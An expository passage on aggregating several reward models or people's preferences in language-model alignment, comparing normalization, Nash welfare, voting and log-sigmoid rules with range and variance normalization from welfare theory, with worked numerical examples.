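The normalization operator that Wang and colleagues took from earlier work for *MPO* also removes offsets but not differences in spread. Z-scoring removes both. *DARC* (2026), which chooses among candidate responses while hedging against disagreement between scorers, z-scores each scorer's ratings over all the candidates for a prompt. When max-min is applied to z-scores, the worst-served reward is the one furthest below its own average in standard deviations. This definition is usable, but it assumes that a standard deviation is worth the same to everyone, an assumption known in welfare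 theory as variance normalization.

### Nash welfare and multi-party RLHF

Nash welfare multiplies the parties' gains together. If all of Ben's scores double, his gain from every response doubles and so does every product, so the ranking of responses stays the same. This is an advantage when reward models are learned from pairwise choices, because a uniformly noisy annotator has a uniformly shrunken scale, which doesn't affect the ranking. The ByteDance system described earlier multiplies its objectives' scores, so dividing each objective's scores by their range doesn't change which list has the highest product, but subtracting the lowest score can.

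Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply this rule to what they call multi-party RLHF. They first posted the work in March 2024 and have since revised it. Their method keeps a record of which party made each comparison and works in three steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward function for each party. Each reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and response, and the parties' weights share a small number of underlying dimensions, so data from one party helps to estimate the others.
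2. Put a confidence set (a range of plausible values) around each party's estimated weights.
3. Choose the policy whose welfare is highest when every party's weights take the least favorable values in their confidence sets.

The welfare in step 3 can be Nash, utilitarian (the sum or average) or egalitarian (the lowest). Zhong and colleagues motivate the method with an example of two equally large parties and three responses:

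| Response | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a developer pools everyone's choices, each response wins half its comparisons, so a single reward model scores them equally. With a separate reward model for each party, the Nash and egalitarian rules both select the compromise, response 2, while the sum leaves a three-way tie. Doubling party 2's scores breaks the tie in favor of response 3, party 2's favorite, but the Nash and egalitarian rules still select response 2.

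Nash welfare needs a zero point for each party, and the choice of zero can decide the outcome. The first version of the paper uses each party's lowest reward for the prompt as its zero. If a fourth response is added that party 1 scores at 0 and party 2 scores at −1, nobody would choose it, but it moves party 2's zero down by 1. Party 2's gains from the first three responses become 1, 1.5 and 2. The products are now 1, 0.75 and 0, so response 1 wins, although party 2 likes it least of the original three. The egalitarian rule also switches to response 1.

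This can make sense in a negotiation, since someone with a bad fallback will accept less. Here the fourth response is only the worst item in the set, not what happens if the parties fail to agree, so the endpoint problem of min-max normalization returns. The reference policy's average score would be a more natural zero, because it is what each party gets without reward training. But some responses would then leave a party with a negative gain, and two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so the developer would have to rule such responses out.

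The revised paper's egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest expected reward without first subtracting a zero point from each party's reward, so its result depends on how the developer codes the features. Adding the same vector to every response's features leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, but it shifts each party's reward by a different constant, which can change the max-min result.

Most of the theory concerns sampling error. When there are many parties and few shared dimensions, the error in each party's reward depends mainly on the number of shared dimensions rather than the much larger number of features. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling all parties, and the pooled models stayed well short of it however much data they had. The simulation used known rewards and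 nine possible actions, with no language model.

It is less clear how much the choice of welfare rule matters in practice. In a 2022 experiment, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to find agreement among people with different views. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian versions got similar ratings, both on average and from the most dissenting participants. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data and argue that the experiment neglected the zero points.

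### Voting over responses and policies

A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's pooled choices is already using something close to a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. At the best fit, each response's average predicted chance of winning a comparison equals its actual chance. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted chance, the rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which is how often a random person prefers a response to a random alternative. Borda scores count choices and ignore intensity, so the pooled reward model in the earlier example sided with the 70% majority however strongly the minority felt.

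*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses voting because the scale of a person's reward function can't be learned from how they act. Their best policy stays the same if the function is doubled or a constant is added to it. Summing the rewards would make the outcome depend on this unknown scale, so the paper uses only each person's ranking of policies, which the scale doesn't affect.

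Policies can't be ranked by listing them all, because there are infinitely many. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state taking each action. These descriptions fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A person's expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so a flat cut separates the policies they like less than a given one from those they like more. The policy's rank is the fraction of the volume on the worse side, which is the chance that the person prefers it to a policy drawn at random from the solid.

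With ranks defined this way, the usual voting rules carry over:

- **Borda count** chooses the policy with the highest total of ranks.
- **Approval voting** counts the people who rank a policy above a set share of all policies, such as 90%.
- **Max-quantile fairness** raises the lowest rank as far as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%.
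- **The proportional veto core** lets any group with a given share of the people veto the same share of the policies.

They tested some of these rules on a simulated inspection problem with five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or in an incident. An inspector can visit one at a time. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor to imitate arbitrary scales. In the table, the Gini index measures inequality between people (0 is perfect equality), and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of their results:

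| Rule | 5 people: Gini | 5 people: Nash | 10 people: Gini | 10 people: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Raw max-min | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The voting rules did much better, but the comparison favors them. Alamdari and colleagues measured each person's results on a scale from 0 for that person's worst policy to 1 for their best, but applied the sum and max-min rules to the deliberately distorted raw rewards. The researchers did not test a sum or max-min of the rescaled rewards, which might have done nearly as well.

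These rules can also take a lot of computation. Finding the policy that is the favorite of the most people is hard even to approximate, and exact approval voting is hard when the threshold is above 7/8. General-purpose solvers could still handle the test problems, which had 243 states, six actions and at most ten people. Estimating the ranks took 500,000 random policies for each problem and up to two hours on 20 parallel processes, after which each rule ran in under ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions would need better algorithms. For a language model, every partly written response is a state, so there are too many states to apply the method directly. The percentile under a reference policy, described earlier, is a related method that takes much less computation because it ranks single responses against a few samples.

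Like ranks within a sampled group, the results of voting rules depend on which alternatives are included. Halpern and colleagues warn that Borda scores change when someone adds near-copies of a response, which language models easily produce by paraphrasing. The volume-based ranks have the same weakness. If the only responses are Ana's favorite, a, and Ben's favorite, b, max-quantile fairness gives each a probability of one half, whatever Ana's and Ben's reward scales. If someone adds a paraphrase of b that both people regard as equivalent to it, more of the possible policies favor b, and the probability of a falls to 0.29.

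### The log-sigmoid transformation

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* still sums the rewards, but transforms each one first. The goal is for the trained policy to produce the responses that the reference policy would give if it gave only good ones. The target probability of a response is then proportional to its reference probability times its chance of being good. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward), so the reward has to be the logarithm of the chance of being good.

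They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of this is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. If the judgements on different properties are independent for any given response, the chance of being good on all of them is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

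u = ln sigmoid(r1 − r1_ref) + ... + ln sigmoid(rK − rK_ref).

Their example compares two responses on two properties. The balanced response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, while the lopsided one beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The log-odds are 2.20 and 2.20 for the balanced response, and −0.20 and 4.60 for the lopsided one. Both pairs add up to 4.39, so a raw sum treats the responses as equal. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the transformed sum favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

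The transformation does this by flattening out as the reward rises. One more point of reward increases the transformed reward by about 1 minus the current chance of being good, which is 0.55 at a chance of 45% and 0.01 at 99%. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar problem, that a linear sum can hide a dangerously low reward behind several slightly good ones. It uses a threshold for each reward, above which further gains count for little.

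Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on public helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the reference policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every strength of the KL penalty. It also won more often when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 samples, so the gain did not come only from more stable training. The raw baseline got worse as the policy moved further from the reference, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the reward models' errors.

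This measure suits the transformed sum, which is designed to do well on both properties. The comparison also leaves out a sum of z-scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simpler fix for the scales would have achieved.

In ablations on helpfulness alone, centring and the log-sigmoid helped only when used together. Centring by itself changed nothing, as expected, because a constant for each prompt cancels. The log-sigmoid by itself gave worse results than the raw reward, because it measures every response from a score of 0, which means something different for each prompt under Bradley–Terry.

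### What centring assumes about the scale

Centring corrects the offset but not the scale. The formula treats r − r_ref as true log-odds in the same units for every property, so it assumes each reward model is well calibrated. A model trained for so long that its scores are spread twice as widely as they should be violates this assumption.

Above the reference level, a scale mismatch does little damage. In the two-property example, doubling the second property's centred scores changes the ratio only from 1.8 to 2.0, while the raw sum goes from a tie to favoring the lopsided response by a factor of 11. Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line and gives little protection. For example, a response with centred scores of −4 and −1 ties with one scoring −1 and −4 under either sum. Doubling the second property's scores makes the first response about 24 times as likely as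 the second under the log-sigmoid sum, and 20 times as likely under the raw sum.

The transformation doesn't help Ana and Ben if each person's reference level is halfway between their scores for a and b. Ana's transformed scores then differ by 1 and Ben's by 0.5, and the odds of a over b rise by a factor of 1.65, the same as under the raw 50/50 sum.

The method uses reference levels instead of weights. A lower reference for one property means that more responses already count as good on it, so training concentrates on the others. For helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. To train on both helpfulness and harmlessness, they used the 75th percentile for helpfulness and the median for harmlessness, because the best raw weighting had also favored helpfulness. They estimate these percentiles by predicting the mean and standard deviation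 of the scores for each prompt. They could use the same predictions to put the rewards on a common scale, but they use them only to set the references.

When each reward represents a person's preferences instead of a property of the text, setting the reference level means deciding what that person should find good enough. Using the same percentile for everyone isn't as neutral as it looks, because it counts the same share of the reference policy's outputs as good enough for someone who likes nearly all of them as for someone who likes almost none.

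## How these rules correspond to range and variance normalization of utilities

Economists faced the problem of Ana and Ben long before reward models existed. The standard theory of choice under risk represents a person's preferences by a utility function with an arbitrary scale, so adding Ana's utility to Ben's requires choosing a scale for each. Two scales that welfare theorists have proposed match rules that developers use for reward models.

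### Range normalization

Range normalization rescales each person's utility so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Adding up the rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. A person's choices between lotteries determine the utilities of the other options. If Ana is indifferent between getting response c for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of her favorite response and a 30% chance of her least favorite, then c has a utility of 0.7 for her. This suits language models well in one respect, because a policy is itself a lottery over responses, and its average reward corresponds to the lottery's utility.

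Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule by weakening the axioms of Kenneth Arrow, who had shown that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that society's ranking of x and y should depend only on how people rank x and y. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part that forces society to ignore how strongly people prefer one to the other. They argue in the abstract that we can't claim Ana prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x without also comparing x and y with other options. On this view, any rule that infers strength of preference from a set of options will depend on that set, so it is unsurprising that adding a seventh response changed the min-max winner in the earlier example.

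Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society all obey expected utility theory, and society follows every unanimous preference, society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add an axiom that society must be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength as a difference d in utility scaled from 0 to 1, so society's indifference means w1·d − w2·d = 0, and the weights must be equal.

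This proof doesn't justify the 0-to-1 scale, because the scale is built into the definition of equal strength. If strength were measured in standard deviations, the same steps would lead to variance normalization. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a normative judgement, and that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't.

Computer scientists often normalize utilities for more practical reasons, which Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects. Giving every voter the same total to spread over the options resembles giving each voter one vote, for instance. Aziz adds a guarantee that is useful when training only approaches the best policy. Suppose a policy reaches 80% of the highest possible sum of normalized utilities. Then no other policy can give everyone more than 1.25 times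 as much utility, and this stays true if someone rescales any person's utility. (The argument works for any positive weights, so it supports using some weighted sum rather than range normalization in particular.)

### Variance normalization

Variance normalization divides each person's utility by its standard deviation over a stated distribution of options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the main case for it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts, but the theories, like different people's utilities, lack a common unit. Their standard is "equal say", meaning that two theories the person finds equally credible should have equal influence on her decisions.

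They argue that range normalization fails this standard. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and she gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalization treats a lie under the second theory as equally bad as the worst possible outcome under the first, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the absolute ban is only 0.000001%. Range normalization gives far more influence to a theory that sorts almost all options into two distant groups than to one whose extremes are rare.

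Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' first formal argument starts from a flat theory, which scores every option the same and so has no influence on the choice. They measure any other theory's influence by its distance from the nearest flat theory. Suppose a reward model scores four responses 0, 0, 0 and 4. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest flat model gives every response 1, and the distance is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 9), or about 3.5. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. If distance instead means the largest single difference, the nearest flat model gives every response 2, the distance is half the range, and the same argument supports range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct.

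Their second argument borrows from the theory of voting power. Suppose a developer adds a tiny weight on Ana's reward model to a total that already combines many others. This changes the choice between a and b only if the others nearly tie, and a larger gap between Ana's scores for a and b can overcome a larger difference in the others' total. Her chance of changing the choice is therefore proportional to her gap. She also gains that gap when the choice changes, so her expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared gap is twice the variance, so people with equal variances have equal expected gains. Someone who counts only the chance of changing the choice would instead equalize the average absolute gap between two options.

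The proof assumes that the other voters' total favors no option. This assumption fails when several people on a panel usually agree, which is why two of the dean's three criteria had extra influence despite having equal spreads. The proof also assumes there are many other voters, but Ana and Ben each have only one.

Amartya Sen doubted in 1970 that the 0-to-1 scale was uniquely fair, since one could just as well set the worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. If everyone has the same number of options, this equalizes the distance from the worst option to the average. Rame and colleagues did almost the same thing when they rescaled their image rewards to have a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's alternative because it treats mirror-image preferences unequally. Suppose Ana finds 99 of 100 responses fine and one terrible, while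 Ben finds 99 mediocre and one wonderful. If the gap between the two levels is 1 for both people, Ana's average is 0.99 above her minimum and Ben's is 0.01 above his, so Sen's alternative would give Ben 99 times Ana's weight.

### Matching the code to the theory

Each engineering rule has a counterpart, and the rules differ in which options they use to set the scale:

| Engineering rule | Counterpart in welfare theory | Options that set the scale |
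|---|---|---|
| Min-max within a group | Range normalization | Responses sampled for one prompt |
| Z-score within a group | Variance normalization | Responses sampled for one prompt, as often as the policy produces them |
| Frozen z-scores | Variance normalization | The starting policy's responses to many prompts |
| Sum of ranks within a group | Borda count | Responses sampled for one prompt |
| Sum of percentiles under a fixed policy | Borda count | That policy's responses to one prompt |

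A z-score weights each option, here a response, by how often the sampling policy produces it. If the policy writes long answers twice as often as short ones, long answers count twice as much in the standard deviation. In min-max scaling, frequency matters only because a rare response may be missing from the sample.

Ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1 are the range-normalized utilities of someone who regards every step in their ranking as equally large. If there are no ties, everyone's ranks have the same range and the same standard deviation, so the choice between range and variance normalization does not matter.

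The inputs don't match as closely, because annotators choose between responses rather than lotteries. Suppose Ana picks a over b 95% of the time and c over b 80% of the time. The fitted rewards for a and c are then 2.94 and 1.39 above b's, and min-max normalization puts c at 0.47. If Ana's choices between lotteries would put c at 0.7, her normalized reward for c differs from her normalized utility even before Ben's rewards are added.

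### Attainable policies and sampled responses

In the theory, the options are what a decision-maker could choose, which for a developer are policies. Applying range normalization literally would require each person's best and worst attainable policy, and the worst would probably write gibberish. Suppose Ana's model gives gibberish −30, Ben's gives it −5, and both score sensible responses from 0 to 2. The ranges are 32 and 7, so among sensible responses Ben's model would have about 4.6 times the influence of Ana's. The code's departure from the theory is an improvement because sampling from a policy that almost never writes gibberish avoids this problem.

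A comparison set that changes during training is harder to defend. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered weighting the options by the decision-maker's current beliefs. They rejected this because the relative scale of two theories would shift whenever she learned something, and she might choose an option knowing that she would immediately regret it. They propose using the beliefs she held before any evidence. The nearest equivalent in training is to keep normalizing with the starting policy's statistics, as Xu and colleagues did.

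Suppose Ana wants answers to cite a source, and her model gives 1 to those that do and 0 to those that don't. At first, half the answers have citations, so the gap between 0 and 1 is two standard deviations. The gap grows to 3.3 standard deviations when 90% have citations and to 10 when 99% do. So if z-scores use the current policy's statistics, the policy will give up more of what Ben wants for each additional citation as citations become more common. With frozen statistics, Ana's gap stays at 2. Computing z-scores within groups of 16 limits the effect, because the gap in such a group can't exceed about 4.1 standard deviations.

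Some people's preferences about a policy can't be reduced to scores for its individual responses. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who care about how a decision rule behaves as a whole. For example, a user might want a chatbot to joke about politicians of both parties or of neither, so whether she approves of one joke depends on the answers to other prompts. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single outputs cannot reveal the strongest preferences of this type, even when the researcher knows they might exist. Their examples come from simpler decisions, such as whom to save in an accident, but the proof concerns what the comparisons can reveal, so a reward model trained on pairs also misses these preferences, and rescaling its scores can't recover them.

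### Equal say on every prompt

A policy can choose its response to each prompt separately, so a person's range over all policies is the average of their ranges on each prompt. Suppose a chatbot gets only two prompts, equally often, and Ana's scores span 10 on a medical question and 0.1 on a birthday greeting. Ben's scores span 1 on each. Scaling over whole policies puts 99% of Ana's influence on the medical question and 1% on the greeting, while Ben's is split evenly. Scaling each prompt separately splits both people's influence evenly.

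Now suppose each prompt has only two possible answers, and Ana and Ben disagree on both prompts. With whole-policy scaling, Ana wins the medical question by 0.99 to 0.50 and Ben wins the greeting by 0.50 to 0.01. On a scale from 0 for each person's worst policy to 1 for their best, Ana gets 0.99 and Ben gets 0.50. Per-prompt scaling produces a tie on both prompts. If the policy settles ties by giving each answer half the time, Ana and Ben both get 0.50, so Ana's score falls by almost half and Ben's doesn't change.

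Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to scale over all decisions for a similar reason. Telling a lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, and a rule that rescales each decision separately can't represent the difference. They also prove that every such rule can produce circular recommendations. In their example, three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 score three options:

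| Option | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, rescaling preserves only which one each theory prefers. B then beats A with 70% of the credence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. Reward training with two sampled responses per prompt has the same structure, so it would push a policy from A towards B, from B towards C, and from C back to A, even though the original scores for A, B and C add up to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which favors C. There is no cycle when a group contains all three responses.

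The philosophers admit that scaling over all decisions is hard to apply, because a person seldom knows where one option falls among all the options she might ever face. A developer can estimate the scale by sampling responses to thousands of prompts, computing the variance of the scores for each prompt, and averaging those variances. But this method treats a wide spread as a sign of high stakes, and Ana's scores may spread widely on the medical question only because she is a nurse who judges medical answers consistently.

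### People with a few extreme views

Range and variance normalization differ in how they treat people whose scores are distributed differently. Min-max scaling always sets the gap between a person's best and worst responses to 1. Z-scoring divides that gap by the standard deviation of the person's scores, which gives 2 for someone who splits the responses evenly into good and bad, about 3.5 for someone whose scores spread evenly between two endpoints, and about 10 for someone who dislikes one response in 100 and scores the rest equally.

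Suppose Cara objects to one response in 100 and is indifferent among the rest. Each person in Ana's group likes half the responses and dislikes the other half, and they all like the one Cara objects to. Two people from Ana's group can outvote her under min-max, but it takes six under z-scoring. If Cara objected to only one response in 10,000, z-scoring would put that response about 100 below the others on her scale, and it would take more than 50 people to outvote her.

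One can defend this as equal say, since Cara has no opinion about the other responses and uses all her influence on one. Whether it is fair depends on what she objects to, which can't be determined from the scores. This result also weakens the case against range normalization, because a theory that condemns something very rare gets a very large weight whenever that thing is an option.

Small groups again give a different result from the theory. Only about 15% of groups of 16 responses would contain the one Cara dislikes. In those groups, her objection counts as 4.1 instead of the theoretical 10, and three people from Ana's group could outvote her.

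Statisticians meet the same issue when they add up differences between records on several variables. van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated the average absolute gap between two random observations after each type of scaling. These are their results for samples of 500:

| Shape of the scores | Gap after range scaling | Gap after dividing by the standard deviation |
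|---|---|---|
| Two clusters at opposite ends | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| Evenly spread | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Normal | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| Strongly skewed | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would equalize the average absolute gap to give everyone the same chance of being decisive. Range scaling leaves this gap more than five times as large for clustered scores as for skewed ones. Dividing by the standard deviation cuts the largest ratio between gaps to about 1.5. People with skewed scores are still less likely to decide an outcome, but they gain more when they do.

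### The unit that each rule implies

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, trace the differences between methods of aggregation to the unit that each one implies. For them, a common unit is a change to the outcome that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, as an extra dollar does if everyone values it equally. They apply the idea to lotteries over sums of money, where everybody agrees which prize is best and which is worst:

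- If the unit is a small shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, everyone's utility has the same range, and adding utilities gives relative utilitarianism.
- If the unit is a shift between other prizes, the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prizes.
- If the unit multiplies the chances of every prize except the worst by the same factor, the comparable utilities are logarithms. Their sum is the logarithm of Nash welfare.

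Caradonna and Raines prove that these units and their combinations are the only possible ones if people's preferences are varied enough. They claim only that a planner can consistently treat the resulting utilities as amounts of one thing, not that the utilities measure what people feel.

When people disagree, their reward models don't have the same best and worst responses, and the choice of unit can decide who wins. Suppose Ana scores three responses a, b and c at 2, 0 and −1, and Ben scores them at 0, 1 and −1. If the unit is a shift of probability from c to a, Ana gains 3 and Ben gains 1. Dividing each person's scores by their gain makes Ana's preference for a over b worth 0.67 and Ben's preference for b over a worth 1, so b wins. If the unit is a shift from c to b, Ana gains 1 and Ben gains 2. Their preferences are then worth 2 and 0.5, so a wins. In each case, the person whose favorite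 response defines the unit loses, because they gain more from the shift and their scores are divided by a larger number.

Range normalization falls between these two. It matches a unit that shifts probability from c to a mixture of 57% a and 43% b. Variance normalization, with all three responses equally likely, matches a mixture with 58% a. Both rules pick a here, using almost the same mixture. If a and b were the only responses, no shift could please both Ana and Ben, so no common unit would exist, although min-max and z-scores would still produce numbers that a developer could add.

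### What equal say means for people

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't, so a theory on which little is at stake shouldn't get more influence for the sake of fairness. The same objection applies to reward models for qualities of a text, since giving brevity less influence than helpfulness is unfair to nobody. It doesn't apply to reward models for Ana and Ben, who are people.

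A drawback of equal say is that it ignores how strongly people feel. A patient who depends on the chatbot's medical answers counts for no more than someone with a faint preference about its tone, provided that each has some preference. Some philosophers would welcome this as protection against a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so intense that they override everyone else's. The loss is smaller for reward models, because the spread of a person's scores reflects how consistently they choose as well as how strongly they feel.

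Normalization also stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating all their preferences in proportion. When raw scores are summed, an annotator who chooses as if every difference were huge gets widely spread scores and a larger effective weight. Aziz lists protection against this as a technical reason to normalize. But annotators can still gain influence by exaggerating some differences more than others. Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one party a dictator is vulnerable to lying.

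Suppose Ana's true utilities for a, c and b are 1, 0.8 and 0, and Ben's are 0.7, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.7 for a and 1.8 for c, so c wins. If Ana claims that c is as bad as b, the total for c falls to 1.0 and a, her favorite, wins. Her range hasn't changed, so min-max normalization doesn't prevent this, and the lie also works under z-scoring. Someone labelling pairs can tell the same lie by always choosing a over c and choosing at random between c and b.

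Normalization can also amplify errors in a reward model fitted to little data, because it equalizes the spread of the fitted scores, including their errors. Suppose Ana's true preferences have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors in her model have one of 0.5. Ben has labelled far fewer pairs, so his true preferences have a standard deviation of 0.5 in his model and the errors have one of 1. If the errors are independent of the preferences, z-scoring changes these standard deviations to 0.97 and 0.24 for Ana, and to 0.45 and 0.89 for Ben. The two models then have equal influence, but most of the influence of Ben's model comes from its errors. Regularization may have kept Ben's scores close together because he had labelled so few pairs, and dividing by their standard deviation reverses that effect.

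The developer could shrink Ben's normalized scores in proportion to how unreliable they are. If each person's scores were the best estimates of their preferences, scaled so that the true preferences had a standard deviation of 1, Ana's scores would have a spread of 0.97 and Ben's 0.45. Noise would then affect the policy less, but Ben would have less than half of Ana's influence because he labelled fewer pairs. If he comes from a group that is small or hard to recruit, the correction would reduce the influence of people who are already underrepresented in the data. Collecting more comparisons from Ben would reduce the noise without reducing his influence.
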